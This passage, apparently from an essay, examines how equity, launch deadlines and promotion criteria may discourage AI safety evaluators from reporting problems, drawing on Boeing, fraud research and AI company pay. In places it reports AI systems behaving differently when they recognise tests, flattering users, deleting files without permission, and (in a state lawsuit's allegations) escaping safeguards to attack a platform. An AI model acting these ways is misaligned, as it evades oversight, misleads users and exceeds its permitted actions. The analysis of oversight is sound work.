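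Boeing also had a reason to play down anything that made the MAX seem different from earlier 737s. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the investigation, wrote to other members of Congress that Boeing officials had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at least twice to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. The officials told the FAA that the software operated only far outside normal flight, but it activated within the normal range on both flights that crashed.

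This was a financial incentive for the company, which is different from incentive pay for its engineers. An engineer with no bonus could still know that a finding that led to simulator training would be very unwelcome. The pressure resembles that in the metal mines described earlier, where injuries rose with metal prices.

Boeing's certification staff are the closest parallel to AI evaluators among these cases. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check parts of an aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Their job is to check others' work, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. In November 2016, while the MAX was awaiting approval, Boeing surveyed the employees who did this work. DeFazio and Larsen report that 39 per cent of those who answered perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

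These answers came almost two years before the first crash, so the crashes could not have influenced them. The answers may understate the problem, since people who are afraid to report pressure may also be wary of a company survey. But the figures aren't compared with those from other manufacturers, and they don't separate fear for pay or promotion from other kinds of pressure, such as a manager's impatience.

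The committee also found that employees had raised specific concerns without getting an adequate response. In 2016, a Boeing employee working on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company but didn't pass them to the regulator, and the design did not change adequately, Business Jet Traveler reported. The employee did speak up, so the failure came afterwards, in how the concerns were handled. In June 2018, a supervisor on the assembly line warned senior managers about schedule pressure and other safety problems. That warning is weaker evidence about the crashes because it concerned how Boeing built the aircraft, while the fault in MCAS was in its design.

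The FAA wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 that it was investigating possible undue pressure on certification staff, according to Claims Journal (2020).

The House Transportation Committee blamed the Boeing crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). It stressed that the crashes had no single cause (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, 2020). That summary did not name any bonus plan as a cause. Boeing has since changed its bonus plan, but a company may do that after a disaster whether or not the old plan contributed.

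### How common were these pay plans?

Investigators start with a disaster and work backwards, so they seldom study companies that had the same pay plan and no disaster. If nearly every company rewards cost cutting and low injury rates, investigators will find such a plan after nearly every disaster, even if pay has no effect.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 refineries have such a plan and the other 10 also pay for process safety. If the plan makes no difference to the risk of an explosion, 90 per cent of explosions will happen at refineries that have it. If the plan doubles the risk, the figure rises only to about 95 per cent. Finding the plan at one refinery that exploded therefore hardly helps to show whether the plan is harmless or doubles the risk.

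The real proportion is unknown, but BP's plan does not seem to have been unusual. Maslen and Hopkins write in *Do incentives work?* that companies in hazardous industries have historically left measures of major accident risk out of their incentive schemes. According to EHS Daily Advisor's *Incentivizing Safety*, more than 90 per cent of energy and utility companies have tied executives' pay to environmental, health or safety results since the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Transocean already did so before the explosion.

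A better test would compare companies with different pay plans, but the data hardly exist. Baker and colleagues could not say whether BP's process safety was better or worse than other companies', because the industry did not track or publish process safety data as it did injury data. Changes within one company are more informative than the mere presence of a pay plan, so the fall in completed safety work at Texas City is better evidence than the bonus weights.

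Maslen and Hopkins asked whether incentives influence senior managers in their ordinary work, so their findings don't depend on reconstructing what people were thinking before an explosion. They studied eleven companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining, using interviews, observation and company documents. Their book on the same research, *Risky Rewards*, examines the companies' bonus arrangements.

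Maslen and Hopkins found that people were uncomfortable with the idea that money might influence decisions about safety. They still concluded that incentives affected managers' priorities and behaviour, partly because managers wanted approval and recognition for making a valuable contribution, and could see from a bonus measure what their superiors valued. Maslen and Hopkins therefore recommend that companies that pay for financial results also pay for preventing major accidents.

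This conclusion differs from the view of most of the energy company employees described earlier, who thought that a safety bonus had no tangible effect on safety. This may be because many of those employees had little control over the company's results, while a senior manager can change budgets and schedules. Interviews and observation can show how managers set priorities, but not whether companies with different bonuses have fewer explosions.

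If AI companies are similar, a launch bonus could influence even a manager who is too rich to care much about the money, because earning it would still be a sign of success. An evaluator who asked for a delay four days before release would then threaten the manager's standing as well as the bonus.

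## What do AI engineers stand to lose by speaking up?

A production miner at Murray Energy could lose up to $1,250 if a safety order cost the crew a week of bonuses. Engineers at frontier AI companies can have millions of dollars at stake. Most of that money depends on what the company is worth and on whether they still work there. Much less is publicly known about bonuses for particular results, such as launching a model on time.

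### Pay at OpenAI

OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Calcalist's *OpenAI is paying $1.5 million per employee in equity* puts this at seven times what Google's employees received before the company went public in 2004, adjusted for inflation. Grants vary widely around this average. An investor told Fortune that research scientists at a well-funded start-up can receive grants of $2 million to $4 million.

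Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports figures from the accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary. It employed an average of 110 people that year and spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on share awards. That is about £794,000 in salary and £1.53 million in shares per person, so shares made up about 65 per cent of the cost of staff. The share figure is an accounting cost, and employees could end up with much more or less. The subsidiary also does sales and marketing, so we can't infer an evaluator's pay from these averages.

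In August 2025, the day before OpenAI launched GPT-5, chief executive Sam Altman announced special awards for about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the workforce. *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent* (Gülen, 2025) reports that safety teams were among the recipients. The most sought-after researchers were due several million dollars each, and engineers were due hundreds of thousands on average. The amount depended on role and seniority, and recipients could choose cash, shares or both.

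Altman attributed these awards to "movement in the market" for AI talent and said OpenAI had been considering them for weeks, which suggests they were not a launch bonus despite their timing. OpenAI also planned to pay them quarterly over two years, continuing long after the launch. If people who leave forfeit the remaining instalments, the awards reward staying at the company, much as vesting does. Individual teams may still have launch bonuses, since companies seldom publish pay arrangements in that much detail.

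Until December 2025, new employees at OpenAI had to wait before any of their equity vested. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes a wait of one year, while Calcalist gives six months. Suppose an engineer has a $4 million grant that vests over four years, and OpenAI dismisses her after eleven months. Under a one-year rule, she would keep none of it. Without the rule, she would keep about $917,000 and lose the other $3.1 million. The change therefore makes it somewhat safer for a new recruit to raise a concern, although Walker attributes it to competition for scarce staff.

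*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that OpenAI's employees had received more than $9 billion from at least eight tender offers in five years. Wilson also notes that employees at private companies may owe tax on their shares before they can sell any. Bad news that postponed a tender offer could leave those employees without the cash to pay that tax.

OpenAI's staff still depend on these sales. According to Ingham, Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because of AI safety concerns, though critics suspected that its finances were also a factor.

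### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), which takes its figures from the final prospectus, reports that employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares and another 1.03 billion in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. At the offer price, these shares were worth $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Employees have to pay to turn options into shares, but Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, gives the average price as $2.91 a share, so this would reduce the total by only about $5 billion.

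Early employees own far more than recent recruits. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If these estimates are roughly right, a typical employee had about $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The estimates come from a model rather than individual records.

Most of this wealth was not immediately available. On the first day of trading, current and former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that this group could sell no more than 10 per cent of its restricted holdings. If the limit applied equally to everyone, someone with $10 million in restricted shares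 could sell about $1 million worth that day.

MarketWatch lists four more dates between 15 December and 2 February when holders can sell other restricted shares, with further releases after each set of financial results. An employee whose shares become available on one of these dates has a reason to hope bad news comes after it. So a stock market listing doesn't immediately remove the problem that tender offers create.

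Executives' awards also depend on their staying at the company and on its listing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each received about 2.9 million stock units in 2026, according to Gerut's *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (2026). At the offer price, each award was worth about $244 million, compared with a salary of $1.4 million. The units vest quarterly over several years after the listing, as long as the two remain at the company. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Amodei made US$18 million last year* (2026) likewise describes some of the equity as dependent on continued employment and some as dependent on the listing.

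Neither report describes a condition about launching a model or making one safe. A company can set more specific conditions. Gerut reports that SpaceX tied Elon Musk's awards to targets for its market value and to goals such as establishing a human colony on Mars.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding. The pledges reduce what the founders personally gain from a higher share price, but a founder who plans to fund charities with the shares still has a reason to want that price to be high.

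Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust run by "financially disinterested trustees", who generally have the power to elect a majority of the board. That could help if a safety concern reaches the board, but an evaluator who wants to delay a release four days away would more likely start with her manager, who probably owns equity.

### What one concern could cost

Suppose an engineer holds $10 million in equity, about what a typical Anthropic employee may have had at the listing. She has $4 million vested and $6 million unvested. If she raises a concern that lowers the company's value by 1 per cent, she loses $100,000. If raising it also increases her chance of dismissal by five percentage points, she loses another $300,000 on average, because dismissal would cost her the unvested $6 million.The two losses respond differently to changes in her circumstances:

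| Her situation | Loss from a 1 per cent fall in value | Expected loss from a 5-point rise in dismissal risk |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million vested, $6 million unvested | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| She has sold all her vested shares | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Half of the unvested shares have since vested, with no new grants | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| A new employer would replace two-thirds of what she forfeits | $100,000 | $100,000 |
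| Dismissal would also cost her the vested shares | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Selling shares protects her against a fall in the company's value but not against dismissal. Over time she has less to lose from dismissal, unless the company keeps giving her new grants. The last row resembles what an employee faced under OpenAI's old exit agreements if she lost her job and refused to promise not to disparage the company.

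These figures are illustrative. Nobody has published an estimate of how much raising a safety concern increases an AI engineer's risk of dismissal, and it might have no effect. But her own estimate of the risk could rise by several percentage points if a colleague lost his job after objecting to a launch.

A 1 per cent fall in value would also be hard to notice at a listed company. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and at $88.30 on the second, according to MarketWatch. Someone with $10 million of shares would have lost about $900,000 in that 9 per cent drop. An engineer who sees movements this large could reasonably ignore a possible loss of $100,000. Investors may also never hear about a concern she raises internally, unless it delays a product they expect.

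An engineer may care more about her colleagues' losses than her own. A 1 per cent fall from the offer price would cost the holders of Anthropic's staff awards about $2.3 billion in total, or an average of roughly $439,000 per employee. By comparison, the Murray miner who hid his shoulder injury was sparing his colleagues a loss of at most $250 each.

### Stock options and false accounts

Research on accounting fraud provides some statistical evidence that equity can keep ordinary employees quiet. False accounts usually make a company look more profitable than it is, which raises its share price. Employees with stock options gain while the deception lasts, and one who exposes it reduces the value of her own options.

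Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, tested whether companies take advantage of this. They studied 784 cases at 663 American companies that shareholders sued in class actions between 1996 and 2011, according to Human Resources Online's *Shares in return for silence*. They compared the options these companies gave ordinary employees while misreporting with the options they gave in other years, and with those given by similar companies that had not broken the rules.

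Fortune (2017) reports that companies accused of misreporting granted 14 per cent more options during the alleged misreporting than companies that nobody had accused. Their rate of granting options fell by 32 per cent after the alleged misreporting stopped. Among the accused companies, those that no insider exposed had granted options equal to 2.44 per cent of all their shares, 78 per cent more than the 1.37 per cent granted by those that a whistleblower exposed.

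Call and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits an attempt by managers to discourage whistleblowing, but they inferred this motive from the size and timing of the grants. In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

A company with an inflated share price has other reasons to grant options. Employees may value options more while the price is rising, which would make them a cheap substitute for salary. The company may also be recruiting heavily because it appears to be growing. Both reasons would disappear once the misreporting was exposed and the price fell. Comparing a company with itself in other years doesn't rule out these explanations, because the share price changes at the same time as the misreporting.

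The 78 per cent difference also has more than one possible explanation. Generous options may make employees more loyal without making them afraid of losing anything. Companies that whistleblowers exposed may have had more unhappy staff, or misconduct that was easier for ordinary employees to see. Because the sample contains only companies that shareholders sued, it also leaves out any fraud that employees kept hidden. If options helped to hide those frauds, the study would understate the options' effect.

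Rajgopal has also attributed employees' silence to causes other than stock options. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016), he argued that whistleblowing is less likely in companies with a poor culture, and that employees stayed silent during a scandal at the bank Wells Fargo because they feared losing their jobs.

These findings seem to conflict with the earlier study of stock options and workplace injuries, which found fewer injuries and no sign that employees had become less willing to report hazards. The results may differ because of who benefits from a report. A warehouse worker who reports a broken guardrail protects herself and her colleagues, but a bookkeeper who reports false accounts makes them all poorer. An AI evaluator is usually closer to the bookkeeper, since a faulty model mainly endangers people outside the company and a successful launch may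 raise the value of her equity.

Silencing an AI evaluator might take a smaller financial incentive than silencing someone who finds accounting fraud, because an ambiguous test result is easier to dismiss than a false entry in the accounts.

### Other jobs and money in the bank

Dismissal is less frightening for someone whom rival companies want to hire. Calcalist reported that Meta offered some AI researchers salary and stock worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and as much as $1 billion in a few cases. These offers went to a few exceptional people, but Walker reported in December 2025 that pay for AI engineers generally had risen by more than 30 per cent in a year, while the average package for new start-up employees was half what it had been in 2022.

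A new job may still not replace the equity an engineer forfeits. Suppose Anthropic gave her options on shares then worth $500,000, at the average option price of $2.91. At the offer price of $83, those options would be worth about $13.8 million after she paid for the shares. If half were still unvested, dismissal would cost her $6.9 million. To make up for this, a new employer would have to match the gain on her unvested options, not just their original value. Engineers who joined before a large rise in the company's value are therefore in the weakest position, unless most of their equity has already vested.

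Some competitors might hesitate to hire an engineer known for delaying launches, since they have launches of their own. Others might count that history in her favor, especially for a safety job. An engineer who believes that nobody should be building such systems may not want to work for any of these companies, so their offers won't make it easier for her to speak up.

Money already in the bank provides more dependable protection. If the engineer in the example lost her $6 million in unvested equity, she would lose 60 per cent of her holdings. A colleague with the same unvested amount who had already sold $40 million of shares would lose only 13 per cent of the combined total. The expected loss in dollars is the same for both, but the colleague can bear it much more easily. Tender offers therefore give staff a reason to avoid bad news before a sale, but make them better able to bear the financial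 loss from speaking up after it. Wealth doesn't give them a reason to speak up, though, and some will have grown used to earning this much.

Equity can also give staff a reason to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that shareholders do better in the long run when someone stops a fraud before it gets out of control, so executives who own stock should be more willing to report one. A similar argument applies to a dangerous model if the company would pay for the damage.

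Suppose a disaster would halve the company's value and cost the engineer $5 million. A warning that lowered the chance of disaster by two percentage points would save her $100,000 on average, offsetting her loss from the 1 per cent fall in value. To make up for the risk of dismissal as well, it would have to lower the chance by eight points. Few warnings about a single test result are likely to make that much difference. The harm might also come to light only after she has sold her shares.

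How soon an engineer can sell her stock affects her incentive to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* cites work by Rose, Brink and Norman that found that unrestricted stock, which the owner can sell at any time, discouraged whistleblowing. An owner who can sell right away gains from keeping the price high, while one who has to wait a year has more reason to worry about a flaw that might emerge before then. Anthropic's sale restrictions may therefore reduce this discouragement somewhat. However, results for executives may not apply to engineers. *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management* (Holderness et al., 2019) points out that ordinary employees differ from executives in ways that probably change how equity affects them.

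Unvested equity ties an engineer's wealth to the company's future, which gives her a reason to want serious flaws found, but she loses the equity if the company dismisses her for finding them. A restriction on selling shares she already owns gives her the same long-term interest without that risk. Paying evaluators in cash would remove their interest in the share price, but if the cash came in instalments that stopped when they left, they would still have a reason to fear dismissal.

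## Do launch deadlines and promotion criteria discourage bad news?

An evaluator paid only a salary would still face launch deadlines and promotion decisions. Researchers have studied a similar situation in ordinary software projects, where staff often have to choose between reporting a problem and meeting a deadline.

### The mum effect

People working on a software project often know that it is in trouble before senior managers do. Researchers call the reluctance to pass on this news the mum effect. *Reporting bad news on software projects* points out that people who report it often lose face, and in extreme cases lose their jobs.

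For *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007), Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed project managers about how they described progress to their superiors. The managers biased 60 per cent of their reports, and optimistic bias was twice as common as pessimistic bias, so about 40 per cent of reports made a project look healthier than the manager thought it was. The managers supplied these figures themselves and may not have admitted to all of their bias. The pessimistic reports show that managers can also benefit from exaggerating a problem, perhaps because it wins a project more time or staff.

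Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) modelled this reluctance in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* and designed an experiment to test the model. They varied how much damage a project's failure would do if nobody reported the problem, and considered reports to outsiders as well as within the organisation. Later experiments found that the expected damage affects whether people think someone ought to report a project's true condition. An AI evaluator may be least sure about the size of that damage. If a model deletes files without permission, she can't easily tell whether she has found a nuisance or an early sign of something dangerous.

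*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) describes a laboratory experiment on how blame and time urgency affect willingness to report a problem. The experiment used an existing model of whistleblowing in which a person first judges whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether reporting it is her own responsibility, and finally whether she is willing to do it. Blame affected willingness both directly and through the two earlier judgements, while urgency affected it only through those judgements.

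Urgency did not always keep people quiet. Park and colleagues suggest that managers could get more bad news by stressing how little time remains to correct defects before delivery, when they begin to do harm. A deadline can therefore encourage an engineer to speak if she sees it as the last chance to fix something, but this depends on whether there is time for a fix. If our evaluator's company could correct the model in four days, the launch date would be a reason to report her result at once. Otherwise, her report could only delay or spoil the launch.

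When an outside vendor was at fault, an employee of the client could become more likely to tell her own managers, as long as the vendor couldn't hide the problem completely. This agrees with Levitt and Snyder's theory that an employer has to pay more for bad news from people who helped do the work. The result is less encouraging for frontier AI companies, because their evaluators mostly test models that colleagues built and can seldom blame an outsider.

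Managers also have to listen. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which people ignored bad news if the person reporting it lacked credibility or was not responsible for reporting problems. This should help an evaluator, whose job includes reporting problems, but managers may dismiss an engineer on another team who notices the same flaw, even if she is right.

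In all these experiments, participants imagined a project or played a role in one. None had unvested equity or would have to work with the same colleagues the next day. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which circumstances affect people's willingness to report than about how often real employees keep quiet.

### Engineers with ethical concerns

Widder and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software practitioners about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist, and included military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Most of these people could recognise a problem without help, but their own insecurity, for example over money, and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do about it. Even engineers in a relatively strong position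 often could not get a concern resolved.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) examined work closer to that of AI evaluators. It drew on interviews with about 25 people in the technology industry, focusing on staff whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. These staff described three obstacles. Their companies organised work around product launches, so ethics had low priority. Companies also rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Ethics staff had little formal power over product teams, so they relied on relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. Ali and colleagues concluded that people who raised ethical issues took a large personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

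The multitask model predicts the first two obstacles. The third concerns an evaluator's influence rather than her effort. If a product manager has learned over two years that an evaluator's warnings are usually right, the evaluator loses that credibility when a reorganisation gives her a new product manager. The experiment on ignored warnings suggests that this credibility matters a great deal.

People with a grievance may be more willing to take part in studies like these, so neither study can show what share of engineers have raised a concern or regretted doing so. Ethics staff at large technology companies also deal with many products that could not cause a catastrophe. Managers might take a warning about a dangerous AI model more seriously, but launching that model also brings in far more money.

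### Hurried testing before launches

Evaluators usually have to test a model late in its development, because earlier versions may behave differently from the one the company will sell. By then, managers may have promised customers and investors a launch date, so evaluators tend to report problems when acting on them would be most disruptive.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 is the best-known example. The Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024) reported that some safety staff felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because company leaders had already set the launch date. One person said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An employee involved in the tests confirmed that they took only a week, but said this was enough time to complete them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged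 that the launch was stressful for its teams.

The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) gave a similar account, again from unnamed sources. It said that safety staff had nine days, worked up to 20 hours a day and relied on incomplete data. After the launch, further analysis reportedly found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. However, OpenAI's own safety report that August rated the persuasion risk as medium, and its rules allowed a release at that level. The hurry may have left a result unchecked, but it isn't clear that slower testing would have stopped the launch.

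Lawsuits have since made stronger claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. It presents the GPT-4o launch as OpenAI's response to a warning from its top safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Those words come from Jan Leike, the head of alignment. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his resignation on 17 May, four days after the launch. Leike may well have said the same thing inside the company earlier, but OpenAI could not have been responding to his public warning when it released GPT-4o.

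In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them said that they discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. Some testers of a new model, o3, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

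Automation could make up for some of the lost time. Suppose testers need 60 days on average to find a flaw and are equally likely to find it on any day. They have a 95 per cent chance of finding it in six months and an 11 per cent chance in a week. If automation makes each day of testing five times as productive, the chance in a week rises only to 44 per cent. Automated tests also mainly look for problems that someone has already thought of, whereas the tester of GPT-4 was describing problems that took people time to discover.

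A short test period suppresses safety concerns before anyone has one to report. This can happen even when testers are willing to speak up and managers listen. The 2024 and 2025 reports are evidence of this kind of suppression. They contain much less about staff who found a serious problem and chose not to report it, and they don't link the rushed testing to anyone's pay.

### The resignation of David Robinson

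The most senior recent account comes from David Robinson, who explained his resignation from OpenAI in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its framework for dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). That is an average of one launch every three and a half months over his whole time there.

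Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks its work requires. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him describing his colleagues as people who "work hard, and try to make good choices". Robinson thinks AI companies should copy the layers of backup and the slow planning of nuclear power stations, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

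A sensational retelling on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives more of the essay. In its account, Robinson said that staff were so busy sprinting that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, and that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. He concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company.

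This suggests that deadlines can silence a concern even when nobody is afraid to raise it. If an evaluator reports that a model failed a test, the company can fix that failure before the launch. But no team can settle a concern like "We are testing these models in the wrong way" before the next launch. A manager may postpone it for one launch after another without ever deciding to ignore it.

Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of the launches, and he was describing the company in general, so his account does not depend on one disputed incident. But it is one person's judgement, and he wrote it to persuade. The published accounts of his essay do not mention bonuses, promotion, or any warning that he softened or withheld. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that he left soon after OpenAI reportedly dismissed three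 safety researchers over an alleged leak, but nobody has reported a connection.

OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Constantin, it had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week because the model failed its safety tests. In that case, at least, bad news reached people who could stop a launch, and they stopped it. But a failed test that the company has already agreed to respect is the easiest kind of bad news to act on. Our evaluator's model passed the official tests, and her evidence was that those tests were unreliable.

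Similar complaints about other AI companies are vaguer. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February, had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". That could refer to deadlines, money or something else.

### What two states allege

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's experimental AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped.

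If staff saw the signs and kept quiet, or if managers overruled them, the case would be direct evidence of suppression. If nobody was looking, a lack of monitoring is the likelier explanation. The complaint's opening allegations don't establish which happened, and they describe no bonus, launch date or warning from a particular employee. The attack also happened during research rather than just before a release, so if haste contributed, it was haste to develop models and not necessarily to launch one.

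Florida made the more direct accusation when it sued OpenAI in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. He also said that OpenAI had ignored such warnings, which implies that staff gave them. No court has yet tested the allegations in either lawsuit. If the cases go ahead, they could produce internal messages like those investigators had at Texas City, including evidence of how launch dates affected what staff wrote.

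### Credit for a release that did not happen

A launch is easy to reward because everyone can see it. An engineer can name the product, count its users and describe her part in it. A safety researcher's best work may be stopping a launch or delaying it by a month, and nobody can see the accident that would otherwise have followed.

An engineer might ask for ten delays, of which one prevents serious harm and nine are unnecessary. Nobody can tell which one mattered, because in all ten cases the people deciding on her promotion see a late product and no accident. Even if they are fair, they can credit her with only a tenth of a prevented accident for each delay, while her record shows the whole delay. A colleague who never asks for a delay will look better in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, the harm may appear after his promotion, or so many people may have worked on the product that nobody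 blames him.

In a promotion contest of the kind Lazear and Rosen described, an engineer could lose by asking for justified delays even if her managers valued each one, as long as they valued launches slightly more.

Google's practices are better documented than those of most AI companies. In 2022 it introduced a review system that rates staff on a scale from "not enough impact" to "transformative impact". Impact could in principle include preventing harm, but an employee has to demonstrate it. In *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018), the software engineer Michael Lynch described trying to demonstrate impact under the earlier system, in which committees of people who did not know him decided on promotions. Lynch had spent much of his time fixing and maintaining old software, and had little to show the committee. He then began to work for promotion instead, avoiding maintenance and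 no longer reporting or fixing bugs unless they threatened his own project's launch.

That is a first-hand example of promotion criteria leading an engineer to report fewer problems. But it is one man's explanation of why he left, and the bugs were ordinary. He might have treated a dangerous fault differently.

Google found a partial solution for one kind of risk, service failures. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) explains that Google judged product developers largely on how quickly they delivered, and a separate group of engineers on whether services stayed up. The developers therefore wanted more releases, while the other engineers wanted fewer. To settle this conflict, Google gave each service an error budget. If the target is that 99.9 per cent of requests succeed in a quarter, the budget is the remaining 0.1 per cent. Developers can release new versions until failures use up the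 budget.

Under this system nobody has to be brave enough to ask for a delay, because both groups agreed in advance on what would cause one. Developers also have a reason to care about reliability, since careless releases use up the allowance they need for later ones. The system works because Google can count failed requests within minutes. An AI company could do the same for some failures, such as deleted files, but it has no comparable measure of whether a model would behave well in untested situations. An error budget is also unsuitable for a major hazard, because the first failure may be catastrophic.

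Frontier AI companies do not publish the standards by which they promote safety researchers. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a former employee's largely admiring account from 2025, describes a company that makes decisions quickly, changes direction suddenly and then commits itself completely. It says leaders rose mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and that skill at office politics counted for less than elsewhere. A safety researcher with a strong argument might do well in such a company. But carrying out an idea usually means building something, and a researcher who persuades colleagues not to build something has less to show reviewers. A company can add other duties to its reviews, as Microsoft has done with security, but reviewers may still give them little weight.

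### Who judges the safety staff?

The effect of promotion criteria depends on who applies them. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026 under Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left the company. The merger was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

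If a research leader's success depends on producing better models on time, an evaluator who delays a model creates a problem for someone who influences the evaluator's rating. Boeing's certification staff were in a similar position. Putting safety and research under one head can also hide disagreements. A dispute between separate heads may go to the chief executive or the board, but a single head can settle it without telling anyone above her.

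There are good reasons for a merger too. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems months before launch, when they are easy to fix and no deadline is at risk. In the multitask model, this would make safety work and output more complementary. Researchers may also trust a colleague's warning more than one from a separate department they see as a source of delays. A leader with "safety" in her title will also find it harder to claim that a failure was someone else's responsibility.

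Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of work. Research on making models safer may benefit from being close to the people who build them. The final decision on whether a test result is good enough for release is more like an audit, so the evaluator's independence matters more. OpenAI has not published how it rates evaluators or whether research leaders decide their bonuses, so outsiders can't tell how far the merger changed their incentives. Heidecke's departure doesn't show this either, because people leave after reorganisations for many reasons.

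### The case for deadlines and early release

Without a deadline, a company might never finish testing, because a cautious evaluator can always ask for another test. A fixed date forces the evaluator to decide which tests matter most and managers to say whether they accept the remaining risk.

OpenAI defends frequent launches mainly as "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. Some problems are too rare for any practical test to catch reliably. If a model wrongly deletes files once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10 per cent chance of catching it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will wrongly delete files about ten times on the first day. Evaluation awareness strengthens the argument, because a model that recognises tests may show its usual behaviour only in real use. Our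 evaluator could reasonably tell her manager that another month of standard tests would teach them very little, and suggest releasing the model to a few customers who have backups.

An episode in 2025 shows both the value of this approach and its main weakness. On 25 April OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The release exposed the problem, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had thought before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The formal evaluations looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. OpenAI went ahead with the launch and later called this the wrong decision.

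The testers did speak up, so this was not the mum effect. Like the loan officers on commission, OpenAI gave more weight to what it could measure than to impressions. It later said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative.

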